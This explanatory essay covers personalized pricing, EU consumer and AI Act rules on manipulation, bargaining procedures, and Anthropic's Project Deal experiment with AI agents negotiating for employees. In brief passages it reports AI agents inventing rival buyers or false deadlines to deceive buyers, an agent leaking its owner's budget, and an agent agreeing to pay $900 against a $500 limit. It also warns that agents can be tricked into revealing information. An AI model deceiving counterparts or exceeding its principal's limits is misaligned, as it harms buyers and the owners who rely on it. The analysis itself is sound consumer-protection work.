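A seller that knows every buyer's limit can take the entire gain from trade without charging anyone more than the list price, if it sets that price high enough. Suppose the item costs the seller 20 and buyers' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The seller can list the item at 100 and send each buyer whose limit is above 20 a private discount that brings the price down to that limit. It then takes the entire gain, which averages 32 per buyer.

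The same rule would work well if the list price had to stay at 60. Buyers with limits above 60 would pay 60, as they do under a single price, and keep their average gain of 8. Buyers with limits from 20 to 60 could buy the item, but would pay all it was worth to them. The seller would earn 24 instead of 16, and nobody would be worse off. A complete ban would also protect the buyers' 8, but it would prevent the sales to low-limit buyers, which are worth another 8 to the seller.

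The difficulty is keeping the list price at 60. A seller normally hesitates to raise its price because it would lose customers, but personal discounts can win those customers back. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, recommended that the FTC compare personal prices with a retailer's real internal baseline price. That would prevent a sham list price, but regulators would also have to notice if the real one gradually rose.

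### European law on manipulation

Since May 2022, the European Union's Consumer Rights Directive has also required traders to tell people, before an online purchase, if automated decision-making has personalized the price. Traders don't have to reveal which data they used or how much personalization changed the price, so the notice has much the same weakness as New York's.

The EU restricts influence as well, through Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. The main prohibition on manipulation covers an AI system only if it meets all of these conditions:

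1. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. They lead someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A neighbouring clause prohibits exploiting people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The exploitation must distort behaviour and cause significant harm, but it need not involve a manipulative technique. Fines for breaking either rule can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

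Most tailored offers would be legal under these rules. A seller who infers that a buyer would pay 80 for a bicycle and asks 79 hasn't deceived the buyer or impaired their judgement. A seller who falsely says that the price will double at midnight, and so gets 99 for the same bicycle, meets the first three conditions, but the buyer's loss of 19 is hard to describe as significant harm. The tired customer who pays 950 for a holiday instead of 800 would probably also struggle to show significant harm.

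The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices leave some room for a stricter reading of the AI Act. They count financial harm, and they treat the scale of the harm and the vulnerability of the people affected as relevant. The Act's preamble adds that harm may accumulate over time. A program that tricked a million people out of 19 each might therefore count as causing significant harm, although the Act leaves unclear whether small losses to different people can be added together.

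The guidelines also state that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from how its developers reward it. A company whose agent learned to invent rival buyers probably couldn't escape the prohibition just by showing that nobody told the agent to.

The airline that charges a bereaved passenger 600 instead of 350 probably wouldn't violate either clause. It hasn't misled the passenger, and the guidelines interpret "a specific social or economic situation" to exclude states anyone can experience, such as loneliness and presumably grief. A company that aimed ruinous loans at people in severe financial difficulty would be at much greater legal risk, because their situation is a recognised vulnerability and the harm is large.

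Older consumer law is often more useful to a deceived buyer. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders from falsely claiming that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush people into a decision. A false midnight deadline is therefore illegal even without proof of significant harm, whether a person or a program invents it.

### One binding offer

A change of procedure can protect a buyer even if the seller already knows the buyer's limit. Suppose that limit is 100, and the seller's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Before any conversation, the buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, *b*. The seller accepts if its cost is below *b*, so the buyer's average gain is

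(100 − *b*) × *b*/100.

This is largest at *b* = 50, where it equals 25. The seller's best response is then to accept if its cost is below 50 and refuse if its cost is above 50. It would do the same if it knew nothing about the buyer, so knowing the buyer's exact limit gives it no advantage.

| Procedure | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Lost in missed trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller knows the buyer's limit and makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer | 0 | 50 | 0 |
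| Buyer makes one binding offer of 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Both limits known, even split | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The buyer gains as much as with an even split, but the seller gains less, and nobody receives the difference. The deal fails whenever the seller's cost is between 50 and 100, which is half of the time, although both sides could still have gained. These failed deals are the less valuable ones, so they account for a quarter of the total possible gain.

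Those missed trades also make it hard for the buyer to stick to the offer. If the seller refuses 50, the buyer learns the seller's cost is above 50 and would now do best to offer 75. A seller with a cost of 30 who expects this will refuse the first offer, because waiting gains 45 instead of 20. The procedure therefore works only if the seller believes the buyer will walk away from a deal that would still benefit the buyer.

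A marketplace could help by allowing each buyer one offer per item, though a buyer might open a second account. A buyer could also use a software agent whose instructions nobody can change during the negotiation, provided the seller can verify this. But sellers run most online shops and have little reason to adopt a procedure that reduces their profit. The buyer also needs a reasonably accurate estimate of the seller's costs. If those costs are actually between 60 and 100, an offer of 50 always fails. If the seller can speak first, it can use what it knows about the buyer to choose a story that raises the offer.

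A right to cancel is a milder protection. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which helps people who bought something when they were tired or under pressure. Flights and most holiday bookings are exceptions, so the customer who paid 950 at midnight would probably not have this right. The right also doesn't help someone who pays 79 for a bicycle worth 80 to them, because they would still rather keep the bicycle than get a refund.

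### Hiding information

Buyers can make their limits harder to predict. They can shop without logging in, refuse tracking, bargain in writing instead of by phone, and wait the same length of time before answering every offer. A fixed delay would remove the clues in reply times that Cotet and colleagues found on eBay. George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers used to have the advantage of being essentially anonymous when the seller set the price, and that personalized pricing takes this away.

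But one buyer's privacy can depend on what other buyers reveal. Suppose 8 buyers will pay at most 60, 4 will pay at most 100, and the item costs the seller 20. If nobody reveals anything, the seller makes a profit of 480 at a price of 60 and 320 at a price of 100, so everyone pays 60. Suppose the seller then offers 55 to anyone who can prove that their limit is low. The 8 low-limit buyers accept and save 5 each. The seller can infer that anyone who stays silent has a limit of 100, and charges them 100.

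The buyers who tell the seller nothing still lose 40 each. Together the buyers lose 160 and save only 40. Economists call this process unravelling, and it is a reason to doubt that letting each person choose whether to share data will protect those who refuse.

Real discounts rarely sort people so neatly, but loyalty programmes work in a similar way, because customers exchange information for lower prices. New York City's bill allows this but forbids businesses from combining purchase history with other data, which should make the sorting less precise. GeekWire reports that Seattle's grocers objected to relying on such programmes because discounts might go only to people who can afford to join. DoorDash, for example, charges $10 a month for its membership.

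Hiding also has a cost of its own. As Myerson and Satterthwaite showed, some worthwhile trades fail when both sides keep their limits secret.

### Sending an agent

A person could send an AI agent to bargain with a seller's software instead of trying to outwit it themselves. The most informative experiment on how this might work is Project Deal, which Anthropic ran in December 2025 with 69 employees in its San Francisco office.

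Each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, the company's AI model, what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each also received a budget of $100. The agents then advertised items, haggled and closed deals in the office's messaging system without consulting their owners. Afterwards the employees met to exchange the goods, which included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls.

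Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Participants didn't know that the models differed between runs, or which run would count. The run that counted, in which everyone had Opus, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

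The stronger model, Opus, got better terms than Haiku. For the same item, sellers with Opus received $2.68 more than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker agent lost roughly 12% to 13% of the price. The same broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

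If both sides have the stronger model, the two effects nearly cancel and the price rises by only about 23 cents, so a good agent may be worth having mainly because other people have one.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices or the chance of a sale, after allowing for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. This is a little surprising, since Herold and colleagues' chatbot got better terms when they told it to compete. The lack of a significant effect here suggests that people can't easily make up for a weaker agent with better instructions.

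#### What the participants noticed

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. People with Opus were slightly more satisfied, but chance could easily explain the difference. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku.

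Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents didn't notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look, because deals that were unfair in opposite directions can also average out near the middle of the scale. The rankings came from only 28 people, so a clear majority might still prefer Opus in a larger study. But the participants saw the results of all four runs before answering, which real customers never would. If they had trouble telling a good agent from a bad one with that help, someone who sees only their own deals would probably find it harder.

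Customers usually put pressure on a bad product by switching to a better one, but someone who overpays by 12% on every purchase may never find out, and so may never change agents. Richer people could also pay for stronger agents and win better terms from everyone else. Independent testers could help by having different agents bargain over the same items, as Project Deal did, and publishing the results.

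The size of the disadvantage is uncertain. The participants were volunteers who worked for an AI company, trading mostly cheap goods with colleagues. Opus may have been better at finding promising deals, in which case the estimates would exaggerate its skill at bargaining. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes other tests of agents bargaining with each other, in which buyers with weaker agents paid only about 2% more, while sellers with weaker agents lost up to 14% of their profit. Nobody in Project Deal bargained for themselves, so it doesn't show whether either model would do better than the person it represented.

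#### An agent that knows its owner's limit

An agent can also reveal information that weakens its owner's bargaining position. In Project Deal, an agent representing an employee called Rowan advertised for a bicycle and said it had up to $100 to spend on the right one. Everyone's budget was $100, but sellers also learned from the message that this buyer might spend all of it on a bicycle. Anthropic warns that in less friendly markets, people may try to trick agents into revealing information or taking actions their owners wouldn't want.

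Agents may ignore their users' spending limits as well as reveal them. In one test that Stanford HAI describes, a buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone, but the agent agreed to pay $900. A spending cap in the payment system would prevent this, because it doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

An owner could deal with leaks by telling the agent less. Someone willing to pay up to 100 could set the agent's maximum at 80, so a seller who extracted this figure could charge no more than 80. The owner would lose any deal that required a price between 80 and 100, a sacrifice similar to that of making a single binding offer. The lower limit works only if the agent can't ask for permission to pay more, since a seller who expects it to ask has reason to hold out.
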